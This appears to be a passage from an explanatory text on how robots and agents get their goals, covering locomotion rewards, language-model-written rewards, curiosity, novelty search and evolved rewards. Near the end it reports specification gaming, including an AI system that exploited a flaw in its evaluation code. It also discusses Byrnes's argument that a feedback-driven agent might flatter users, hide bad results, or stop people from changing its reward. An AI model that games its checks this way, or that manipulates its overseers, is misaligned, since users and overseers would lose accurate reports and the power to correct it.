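Training has since become much faster, even for robots that balance on two legs. Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, on simulated rough ground with random pushes. They used fewer than ten reward terms, where earlier designers had often used more than twenty. They still included rewards for lifting the feet to a certain height, keeping them parallel, holding the torso upright and staying near a default posture.

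Yu and colleagues used 22 reward terms for harder terrain. The designers no longer calculated each step, but they still defined a good step through these terms, many of which correspond to parts of a hand-designed controller. For gait timing, they set a target of 0.4 seconds in the air for each foot. For balance, they rewarded keeping the body upright and 0.68 metres above the ground. For foot placement, a network predicts where a swinging foot will land, and the reward depends on how much of the sole the ground would support there. Performance dropped most when they removed this term or its predictions.

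They also supplied 71 recordings of human movement, totaling just under nine minutes. A further reward term encouraged the robot to move like the people in the recordings. Without it, the simulated robot used more power, for instance 317 watts instead of 214 when it crossed gaps. The recordings were an easy way to improve the movement, since nobody had to describe a natural gait in a formula.

The resulting controller crossed an 80-centimetre gap in 19 of 20 attempts on the real robot and a 90-centimetre gap, wider than any in training, in 17 of 20. It also completed a 1.3-kilometre outdoor route in 40 minutes without a reset.

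Other robots were faster or went further. *FastStair* (2026) describes a humanoid that climbed 33 stairs in 12 seconds and reached 1.65 metres per second. The robot in *SOLO* (2026) walked 1.5 kilometres outdoors without physical help.

Failure rates still depend heavily on the test. *RPL* (2026) reports that a humanoid completed a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in both directions in only six of ten attempts. A single misstep ended an attempt. In November, *STEP* (2026) reported 98 successes in 100 trials on separate obstacles, including stairs that the robot climbed backwards without seeing them. Both failures came at a 70-centimetre gap. The two results are hard to compare because one is for a full course and the other is for separate obstacles. A robot that clears each obstacle 95% of the time would clear ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

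Some of the remaining reward terms protect the robot, while others reflect people's taste. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes a humanoid that took faster steps when its designers removed the terms for foot height or stumbling, but its feet hit the ground with dangerous force. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), one set of reward weights worked for a whole collection of computer-generated robot bodies, but the researchers changed four of the weights for the humanoids because they wanted a better style of walking.

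### Rewards written by language models

A language model might be able to choose reward terms and weights in place of human designers. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system that gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulated environment's code. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code, and the system trained a controller with each. The system then evaluated the controllers with a separate task score and gave GPT-4 the results so that GPT-4 could write better reward functions.

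Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in a standard set for simulated robots and on 15 of 20 tasks for simulated hands. People still supplied the task score, which can be as simple as the distance a robot covers. Training on such a simple score alone may lead to the bootstrap problem. Eureka automated the step from a simple score to a detailed reward.

*DrEureka* (2024) extended this to the reality gap. The language model first wrote a reward that accounted for safety. The system then used the controller trained with that reward to find suitable limits for quantities such as friction. From these limits, the language model chose the randomisation ranges, which people had previously chosen themselves.

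Later papers differ on how much human effort remains. *E-SDS* (2025) reports that its system, which gives a language model measurements of the terrain, removes most manual tuning of humanoid rewards. According to *MAPL* (2026), language models are poor at choosing the numbers in a reward, so people still have to do a lot of tuning. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) addresses this weakness by having GPT-5.5 and another model propose the form of the rules for walking and using recordings of expert movements to determine the numbers. So far, its controllers have walked only in simulation.

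A language model may also just pass on what earlier designers wrote. The clearest case is *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), in which an AI agent ran experiments on a four-legged robot. The agent found its reward terms in public code, adapted them to the robot and tuned them. People had already written down that a walking robot should lift its feet and move smoothly, so the agent could use this knowledge without anyone explaining it again.

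Eureka's results are harder to explain as copying. Most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, yet performed better. GPT-4's training on human text and code probably helped it write sensible candidates, but it could not have learned from that text which candidate would work best on a particular simulated robot. Eureka found that out by training a controller with each one. Earlier designers therefore supplied much of the starting knowledge, and the simulated trials added knowledge of which rewards worked.

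A person still had to write the task score used to judge those trials. MAPL instead uses a language model to compare pairs of movements, then turns its preferences into a reward. This could spare people from writing a formula for good walking, but the judge is now a neural network whose preferences were learned largely from human text. Using a neural judge also brings back the risk that led DeepSeek to avoid one for mathematics.

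## Robots that learn on their own hardware

The four-legged robot ANYmal could not take a step until its engineers had recorded how its real motors behave, because their simulator modelled the motors incorrectly. A robot that learns on its own hardware avoids this problem. It learns about its motors and the floor it has to cross by practising with them, so nobody has to model either one first.

But a robot gathers real experience slowly. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reports that an earlier team trained a controller for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, on 1.2 billion steps of simulated experience. That is about four and a half months' worth, which a suitable simulator can produce in a day. Smith and colleagues used about 20,000 steps on the real robot, one sixty-thousandth as many. A real robot also wears out, and somebody may have to pick it up when it falls.

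### Walking within an hour

Smith and colleagues made up for the shortage of data by having the robot learn more from each step. Their method trains two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and training corrects its estimates much as the vacuum cleaner corrected its estimates for the two rooms. The actor is the controller, and training adjusts it towards actions for which the critic's estimates are high.

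Such programs commonly update the critic once per step. Smith and colleagues updated it 20 times in the twentieth of a second between actions, using stored experience. They ran the updates on a laptop that they could take outdoors. A critic that reuses data this heavily tends to overestimate future rewards, but they found that several standard ways of restraining the network prevented this and worked about equally well.

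The robot began with a minute of random movements, and at first it mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it could inch forwards. After ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance, and after fifteen it moved more cautiously and stayed upright. In all four runs on a padded indoor floor, it learned to walk within 20 minutes, including interruptions.

Smith and colleagues then trained the robot for about 20 minutes each on a memory foam mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a thick layer of bark mulch. In the mulch, where its legs sank in halfway, the robot learned to kick up its front feet and pull itself forward. On the mattress, it learned not to drag the fabric cover along. An engineer preparing a simulator would have had to anticipate the cover. But the robot trained separately on each surface, while a single controller trained in simulation took ANYmal across snow, rubble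 and mud.

The reward was much simpler than ANYmal's. It was highest for any forward speed between a target and twice that target, with a small penalty for turning, and a robot that stood still got half the maximum. The first version measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing. Falling nose first therefore counted as moving forward quickly, and the robot dived onto its head. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

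In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave the same type of robot a harder task, in which it started on its back and had to learn to roll over, stand up and walk. Their program learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen and what reward will follow if the robot takes a certain action. MuZero had learned a similar model for games. The controller then trains on sequences generated by the world model, each 16 steps long, or 0.8 seconds of movement, and a critic estimates the rewards that would come later. The computer can work through thousands of these sequences in parallel while the robot moves. The world model thus serves as the kind of simulator Javed wanted, one that the robot's own experience keeps correcting.

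The robot rolled off its back within five minutes and stood up about 20 minutes later. After about an hour, it walked with a springing gait. The researchers then knocked it over repeatedly with a large pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back on its feet after hard ones.

| | *A Walk in the Park* | *DayDreamer* |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a walking gait | About 20 minutes | About an hour |
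| Human demonstrations | None | None |
| Reward | Forward speed, little turning | Upright body, three joint positions, forward speed |
| Getting up after a fall | A controller from an earlier project | Learned during the same hour |
| Protection for the robot | Narrow range for each joint | A filter that removed rapid motor commands |
| Work during training | People lifted the robot back into the training area | People moved the robot when it ran out of space |

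Wu and colleagues also tried a standard method without a world model. In the same time, the robot learned only to roll over, and people had to free its legs when they locked together. But Smith and colleagues used an improved version of that method and got their robot to walk in a third of the time, so a world model isn't necessary for fast learning. Their robot had an easier task, though, because it didn't have to learn to get up.

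Both teams also supplied knowledge that the training times don't reflect. Wu and colleagues rewarded the robot in stages, first for an upright body, then for the right hip, shoulder and knee positions, and finally for speed. Each term in the reward counted only while the robot satisfied the earlier ones to at least 70%. The 20 minutes of training don't include the work Smith and colleagues did in a simulator to choose their settings. Those settings included the narrow joint ranges, without which the simulated robot made no progress at all.

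### Recovering from damage

Falling over for an hour may be acceptable in a laboratory, but it is too risky for a damaged robot on another planet. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't make hundreds of thousands of trial movements, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". In 2006, he, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that needed only 16 trial movements.

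The robot first made a random movement and measured how its body tilted. A program then produced 15 models of the robot's body that might explain the measurements, and searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the models. After 16 rounds, the program used the best model to search for a gait, which the real robot then used to walk.

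This applies Ashby's point about feedback that divides the candidates. Robots that moved at random instead were less likely to infer the correct body plan. When the researchers removed part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and developed a new gait. They had not told it which leg they would damage, but they had supplied the physics of the simulated models and the fact that the body had eight parts. The program ran about 250,000 simulations, which replaced most of the physical trials.

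Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did most of the computation before their robot was damaged. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. The researchers sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five possible values per leg, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. An evolutionary search simulated millions of gaits and stored the fastest one it found for each combination, producing a map of about 13,000 gaits.

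After being damaged, the robot tries a gait for which the map predicts a high speed. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second but the robot reaches only 0.05, because the gait depends on a missing leg. The program lowers its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for gaits that use the legs in a similar way. It then picks another gait whose predicted speed is high or very uncertain. The search stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted anywhere on the map. If that highest speed is 0.25 metres per second, a gait that reaches 0.23 is good enough.

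| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

After damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to recover. Without the map, a search over the 36 numbers found no working gait, so the quick recovery depended on what the program had computed in advance. The designers also chose how to sort the gaits, but this choice mattered less. When Cully and colleagues sorted them by six measures picked at random from a list of 63, the results were much the same.

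The map described an undamaged robot, and no one had planned for any particular injury. The robot learned from the trials how its damaged body actually moved. *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (2019) points out that this method relies on something else to detect the damage. The paper also explores keeping the controller and changing the shape of the robot's body instead. In most of the cases tested, this restored more movement than changing the controller alone.

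### Practice after human demonstrations

Robots that handle objects usually learn first from human examples. The leading approach uses a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People steer robots by remote control through many tasks, and the network learns to imitate them. A robot trained this way often makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the examples didn't cover.

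In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a method for improving these models through practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe it as follows:

1. They pretrain the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then train it on demonstrations of the task it will practise.
2. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts a person takes over to correct a mistake.
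3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Failed attempts get a very low value.
4. The program uses these predictions to label actions as good or bad. The model trains on all of them, together with their labels, and the robot then asks it for good actions only.

The last three steps can be repeated. To illustrate the labelling, suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt. Ten steps later, it predicts 70. The robot has made 30 steps of progress in ten steps, so those actions have an advantage of 20. If the prediction had risen to 110, the advantage would have been −20. The value function can also trace a failure back to its cause. In an example from Physical Intelligence, a robot can't fit a coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle much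 earlier.

Practice on the real robot more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. It also improved performance on other tasks.

| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts without corrections | 50% more successes per hour, with over 90% of attempts successful |
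| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour, after a drop in the first round |
| Folding one T-shirt with its collar up | 600 attempts without corrections | 97% of attempts successful |

Robots can also become faster than the people who taught them. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a robot that practised plugging in an Ethernet cable. Its large model stayed fixed while a small network learned to adjust the robot's movements. Before practice, the robot's typical attempt took 228 steps, compared with 146 for a person steering it. After practice, the robot's typical attempt took 66 steps, and half of its attempts were faster than any human demonstration. The robot needed 15 minutes of experience, but the session lasted two hours because of resets and other overheads.

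A fleet can gather experience faster than a single robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that shared one controller while they learned to package phones. People first taught the controller with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only put the objects back and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. When a robot failed, the program searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure. It then trained the controller more often on what the robots had done next in those attempts.

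In 120 trials on robots that had not contributed any training data, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, as failures fell from 25 to two. The 79.2% already includes the effect of human teaching, so the robots' own experience produced the improvement. Some part of the system developed a fault every 22 minutes on average, but these faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time.

### Corrections, labels and resets

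Practice of this kind still takes a lot of human work. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people label the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Their method also treats every human correction as a good action, which is not always true. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people who take over a humanoid robot often make hesitant or wrong movements, so its method learns which parts of a correction are worth copying.

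Researchers disagree about whether robots can do without human corrections. *BEE* (2026) calls them indispensable for precise work, because a millimetre's error can ruin a task and free exploration is impractical on a real robot. Its method learns the directions in which people consistently correct a movement, and gives the robot more freedom in the others. With the same amount of practice data, it succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% for the method Physical Intelligence had used on the Ethernet cable. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer interventions than an earlier method and a higher success rate on all five tasks. The phone-packaging robots needed no corrections during their final stage of practice, but only because they had received them earlier.

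In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the labels and most of the resets. They argue that a robot able to tidy up after any failure would already have many of the skills it was supposed to learn. Their robot therefore starts each attempt where the last one ended. If a cube is in the bowl, for instance, the robot can practise taking it out.

A model that processes images and text picks a task from those possible in the current scene, giving more weight to tasks at which the robot often fails. A task with a 40% success rate has a weight of 0.6 and one with a 90% success rate has a weight of 0.1, so the robot practises the first task six times as often when both are possible. The same model compares pictures from before and after each attempt to determine whether the robot succeeded.

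In six hours, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to step in to fix the scene 30 times. Its success rate on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. People measured these rates in separate assessments, so the robot had not just learned to exploit the neural network that judged its attempts. The researchers wrote the list of tasks, specified which scenes allowed which task, and started from a model trained on demonstrations.

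| | Human examples before practice | Corrections during practice | Judge of success | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Tens of thousands of hours, plus examples of each task | On some tasks | People | People |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Demonstrations and corrections | None | People | People |
| Fang and colleagues | Demonstrations | None | A neural network | People, 30 times in 456 attempts |

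### Why manipulation needs more human examples

The most capable manipulation robots depend far more on human examples than the walking robots of 2022, which learned without any demonstrations. Even 10,000 hours of demonstrations would be 30,000 times as long as Smith and colleagues' training run.

Much of the difference comes from the bootstrap problem. A robot that moves its legs at random will sometimes lurch forward a little, and a reward for speed lets it build on that. But random arm movements will never grind coffee beans, press them down, lock the holder into the machine and fetch a cup, so a robot rewarded only for completing the task would have no success to build on.

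Robots can learn some shorter manipulation tasks without demonstrations. Wu and colleagues also trained a robot arm this way to move balls from one bin to another. After eight hours it moved 2.5 balls a minute, close to the speed of a person steering the arm with a joystick. The researchers made the task easier by giving a separate reward for grasping a ball and by making the gripper open automatically above the correct bin. Even with this help, the arm took about two hours to start improving. They trained a second arm near a window, and its performance collapsed when the sun rose but recovered after about five hours of further training.

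Walking is also easier to simulate and score than handling objects such as laundry. Simulating a walking robot mainly requires a model of its body and the ground, and the robot can estimate its speed with its own sensors. Laundry is harder to simulate because it bends in countless ways, and harder to score because somebody has to decide whether a shirt is folded well enough. Designers of walking robots can therefore replace human examples with years of simulated practice, as Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Manipulation researchers often can't do this, so they start with demonstrations and use real practice to correct the robot's mistakes.

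A model that has seen many tasks may need fewer examples of each new one. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a model folded laundry using a robot for which it had no laundry data. The company says the model also matches specialist models fine-tuned for single tasks. All of these skills still depend on human examples, and customers supply more. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), developers adapt the company's latest models to their own applications by uploading data and training the models further.

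Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow language models, starting with imitation on a huge scale and then using reinforcement learning in simulators built from real scenes. If he is right, people will still supply the examples, but most of the practice will move from hardware to simulation. That would reduce wear and resets on long tasks such as making coffee. It would be less useful for the Ethernet cable, where the robot needed only 15 minutes of real experience and an engineer might take longer to measure how the plug bends.

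## Agents given no task, and the question of who sets the goal

A robot can practise folding shirts, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a folded shirt. Some researchers have tried to avoid that decision by giving an agent no task and rewarding it for learning about its surroundings or for doing something it hasn't done before.

### Curiosity as a reward

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for being wrong about what would happen next. The agent predicts the result of each action, and its reward is

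(η / 2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η sets the size of the reward and the double bars with the small 2 mean "square each difference and add them up". If the agent predicts features of 0.2 and 0.5 and then observes 0.6 and 0.2, the squares are 0.16 and 0.09. With η at 2, the reward is 0.25. As the agent learns to predict a place, the reward there shrinks, so it has to go somewhere else to earn more.

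The agent predicts features of the image because, if it had to predict every point, it would keep making errors on details such as leaves moving in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues trained a network to infer from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves' movement doesn't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the network to represent it, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict it.

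They tested this in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, the curious agent learned to reach the vest in every run, while an ordinary agent never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of the runs. It also coped with white noise covering 40% of its view, though the same noise badly affected an agent that had to predict the raw image.

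They then removed the outside reward. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent driven only by curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it learned this because a player who dies early sees only a small part of the game. The agent never got past a pit 38% of the way through, because jumping it takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. This is the bootstrap problem again, since an agent that has never crossed the pit can't learn from the surprises on the other side.

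In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried the same idea in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld the score and the signal that a game had ended, because the end signal can reveal the goal. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive can score well.

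The curious agents scored higher than an agent moving at random in 75% of the Atari games, but did worse in a few, such as *Atlantis*. Random play is a low bar, but in some games the curious agents came close to agents trained on the score itself. A curious agent playing 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* in parallel discovered 11 levels. When two curious agents played each other at *Pong*, the rallies grew long enough to break the program running the game.

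Burda and colleagues give part of the credit to the games' designers, who arrange levels so that a player who keeps seeing new things is usually also making progress. Nobody told the agents to finish a level, but curiosity leads towards the end of a level designed this way. A warehouse or a hospital isn't arranged like this, so an agent that looked for surprises there might learn a lot without doing anything useful.

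### The noisy television

Curiosity of this kind has a well-known weakness. An agent can't learn to predict random static on a television, so its prediction error stays high and it can collect rewards by watching. Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Agents with curiosity and a reward at the exit usually learned to reach the exit when there was no television. They learned far more slowly once it was added, although some eventually got there.

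The features that ignore leaves don't solve this problem, because they exclude only what the agent can't influence, and here the agent's own action changes the picture.

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy, which is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a practical way to measure such improvement. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest round of learning. The reward is that estimate minus the present error, with both expressed as logarithms.

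| What the agent looks at | Error before learning | Error after learning | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar room | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A new corridor | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Static on a television | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching a television that shows unpredictable images, while one rewarded for improving its predictions will explore the corridor instead. In a noisy 3D maze, Hou and colleagues' agent explored more places than agents using rival methods. It also scored higher in Atari games when they combined its curiosity reward with the game's own reward.

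People chose the goal in all of these experiments, even though they named no task. They rewarded some agents for making prediction errors and others for getting better at predicting. An agent rewarded for getting better at predicting could still spend its time memorising the pattern on a wallpaper. Watching static on the television was a success by the agent's own reward, and the researchers could call it a failure only because they had some idea of what exploration was for.

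### Searching for new behaviour

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley applied a similar idea to evolutionary algorithms, which they call novelty search. It discards the fitness function and scores each candidate on how much its behaviour differs from what earlier candidates did:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Here d₁ to d_k are the distances to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 7, the novelty is 4.

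They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze and described each robot's behaviour by where it ended up. An ordinary fitness function would reward a robot for finishing close to the exit. But their harder maze had dead ends very near the exit, and a robot had to move away from the exit first to get out.

| Method | Runs that solved the harder maze |
|---|---|
| Scoring closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
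| Selecting parents at random | 4 of 40 |
| Scoring novelty | 39 of 40 |

Rewarding progress towards the exit worked no better than rewarding nothing. Novelty search stopped rewarding robots for finishing in a dead end once a few had done so, and the search therefore spread to other parts of the maze, including the exit.

Lehman and Stanley had chosen what counted as different, so the robots' better results can't be credited to the lack of a goal alone. Two robots that took different routes to the same corner counted as the same, while one that stopped a little further on counted as new. This choice suits a task where the robot has to get somewhere. Exactly how they described the robots' behaviour mattered less. The search still worked when they recorded 200 points along each route, and it took about three times as long when they divided the maze into only 16 squares.

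The walls mattered much more. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, a robot could count as new just by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, and scoring robots on closeness to the exit solved it in two. The people who drew the original maze, like the designers of *Super Mario Bros.*, had left few new places to go and made the exit one of them.

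### Language model agents that explore a website

By 2026, developers were calling many language model agents "self-evolving". Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, call current research on such agents "largely an illusion". In most of these systems, people supply the tasks, the steps to follow and the reward, and the agents stop improving without them. In others, one agent sets problems for another, but Zhang and colleagues object that people still have to engineer this arrangement. The same is true of Absolute Zero, the model that wrote its own programming problems.

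One alternative is an agent that explores a website without reward before anyone has asked it a question. It reads pages and writes a guide to the site, which it uses to answer later questions.

With a 30-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, this raised the share of correct answers on the WebWalker test from 22.0% to 40.9% and cut the number of steps the agent needed by 17%. The guides also helped other models. A 14-billion-parameter model that read one answered 35.6% of the questions about conference websites, compared with 31.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without a guide.

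The model did not have this ability to begin with. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained model detailed instructions for exploring, its guides lowered its score from 22.0% to 19.5%. To teach it, they used the reward

share of questions answered correctly with the guide − share answered correctly without it

on 600 questions about 20 websites, all with known answers. That is an average of 30 questions per site. If an agent answers six of 30 without a guide and nine with one, the guide earns 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first wrote three guides for each site under a long set of instructions. The smaller model learned to imitate how the best of the three had come about, and then trained on its own best attempts in two further rounds.

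Their training therefore depends on human questions, human answers and a reward, just like the training they criticise. The agent goes without a reward only afterwards, when it visits a new site. Even then, for large sites, a program helps by sorting the pages into groups and ranking them by a formula that counts links, and people set limits on the length of the guide.

The agent decides which pages to read on an unfamiliar site and what to write down, and its guides ended up better than its teacher's. But people had set its goal before it began exploring, and training had put that goal in its weights. It learned what makes a guide good from 600 factual questions. An agent trained on questions about broken links or misleading prices would presumably explore the same sites differently.

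### Rewards that evolve

Animals have goals that no designer wrote down for them, so evolution might provide a machine's goal too. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated creatures on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in and carnivores to avoid. Each creature inherited a neural network that rated how good its present situation was and stayed fixed throughout the creature's life. A second network chose the creature's moves and learned to repeat those that led to higher ratings.

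Ackley and Littman wrote no fitness function. Creatures that found enough food had offspring, which inherited both networks with small mutations but nothing that their parents had learned. A creature that rated carnivores highly would learn to approach them and would probably die without passing on its ratings. Evolution thus selected the goals, and the creatures learned how to reach them. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than those that did only one. Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far beyond the planned end, and it eventually died out.

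Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can help an animal survive and reproduce only if the animal is born with some way of evaluating what happens to it. Pain is an example, because many things that hurt also reduce an animal's chances of leaving offspring. They add that these evaluations have to evolve along with the behaviour they apply to.

In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this into an explicit search for rewards. They separated the reward, which the agent learns from, from the fitness, which measures how well its life went. The best reward is the one for which

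the average fitness of an agent that learns from this reward

is highest. In one of their simulations, food was in one corner of a grid and water in another, and an agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Fitness counted the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry and took no account of thirst. Yet the best reward they found also favoured not being thirsty. An agent has only a limited time to discover that drinking makes eating possible, and it discovers this sooner if drinking is rewarding in itself.

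The search found a goal, drinking, that nobody had listed. But drinking counted as useful because of a fitness measure that people had chosen. Similarly, language models that write rewards for walking robots test them against a task score set by a person. In both cases, people chose the standard for judging rewards instead of the rewards themselves.

Ackley and Littman's world has no overall standard for judging its creatures. Their goals served their own survival, in a world where people had decided what was food and what was dangerous. Someone who wants a machine to clean floors can't expect evolution to supply that goal unless she arranges the world so that only machines that clean floors survive. She would then still be specifying the goal herself, through the environment.

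### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A designer who has to choose a goal can't count on the machine to learn whatever a rough one leaves out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs did something very different from what they intended.

Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures to jump, so he scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures about 15 centimetres tall learned to jump about 7 centimetres, but others evolved into tall towers that didn't move. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres scores 14.5, while a motionless 40-centimetre tower scores 20.

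Krcah then changed the score to measure how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground, so that a tower standing still would earn nothing. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high. They were long poles with a heavy head that fell over head first and swung their feet into the air.

In another case, an evolutionary program called GenProg had to repair faulty number-sorting software. The researchers tested whether the software's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

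More capable systems do this too. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with an evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics chips. Some of the reported speed-ups were false. The company acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results. Kordos and colleagues' walking robot also exploited errors, in its case in the simulator.

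More learning would not have helped in any of these cases. The search for jumping creatures compared scores, and the tower did score higher. A longer search would only have been more likely to find a tower, or a taller one. A robot can measure a floor's friction by sliding on it, but it can't learn that way what its owner wants it to do. Similarly, the creatures could not have discovered from their surroundings that Krcah meant something else, because nothing in the simulator depended on what he meant.

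Vague goals fail in a similar way. Suppose somebody tells a robot to tidy a child's room and scores it on how much of the floor a camera can see. Putting the toys in their box and pushing them under the bed both earn full marks. With practice, the robot will get better at whichever is quicker, probably pushing them under the bed.

Lehman and colleagues report that researchers usually solved such problems by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour, which they could do only after noticing the mistake. One evolved lens system met every formal requirement but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to rule this out, because no optical engineer would have proposed it.

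### Rewards that users adjust

A machine can learn what people want if its experience includes their reactions, and Silver and Sutton base their proposal for the goals of future agents on this. They point out that many existing measurements could serve as rewards, such as profits, exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. No single measurement would produce an assistant that does whatever its user asks. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's request, then keeps adjusting the combination in response to the user's feedback.

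Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness, and the network begins by adding her daily steps, in thousands, to her hours of sleep.

| Advice | Steps per day | Hours of sleep | First reward | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk late into the night | 20,000 | 5 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 |
| Walk less and go to bed | 10,000 | 8 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 4 × 8 = 42 |

Under the first reward, the assistant tells the user to walk late into the night. When she reports that she is exhausted, the network quadruples the weight on sleep, so going to bed now earns more reward than walking. After this one piece of feedback, the assistant can learn from thousands of measurements before she gives another.

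Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's feedback at the top and the measurements below. Singh, Lewis and Barto's search has the same structure, except that its top level is how well the agent is fed rather than how satisfied the user is. The designers no longer have to choose between steps and sleep, but they have decided that the user's satisfaction is the goal, and how and when to ask about it.

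They think this makes agents safer in one respect, because people can correct a bad reward before it does much damage. In their example, a machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and signs of human concern would change its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system. They admit that it can't guarantee that the machine's goals will perfectly match what people want.

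Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that the proposal leaves the central technical problem unsolved. If an agent's top-level goal is good user feedback, a capable agent has a reason to influence that feedback. The fitness assistant could get good feedback by improving the user's health, but also by flattering her, hiding bad results or persuading her that exhaustion is a sign of progress. If the paperclip machine can plan ahead, it can foresee that worried people will change its reward and that it will then make fewer paperclips. It therefore earns more of its present reward by keeping people from worrying or from making the change.

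Silver and Sutton give a partial answer in their own paper. They expect an agent to notice when its behaviour causes distress and to change that behaviour, and they point out that experiments in the physical world take time, which slows the agent's improvement. Both points are reasonable for an agent whose mistakes are visible, but they don't address Byrnes's worry about an agent that has learned to hide them.

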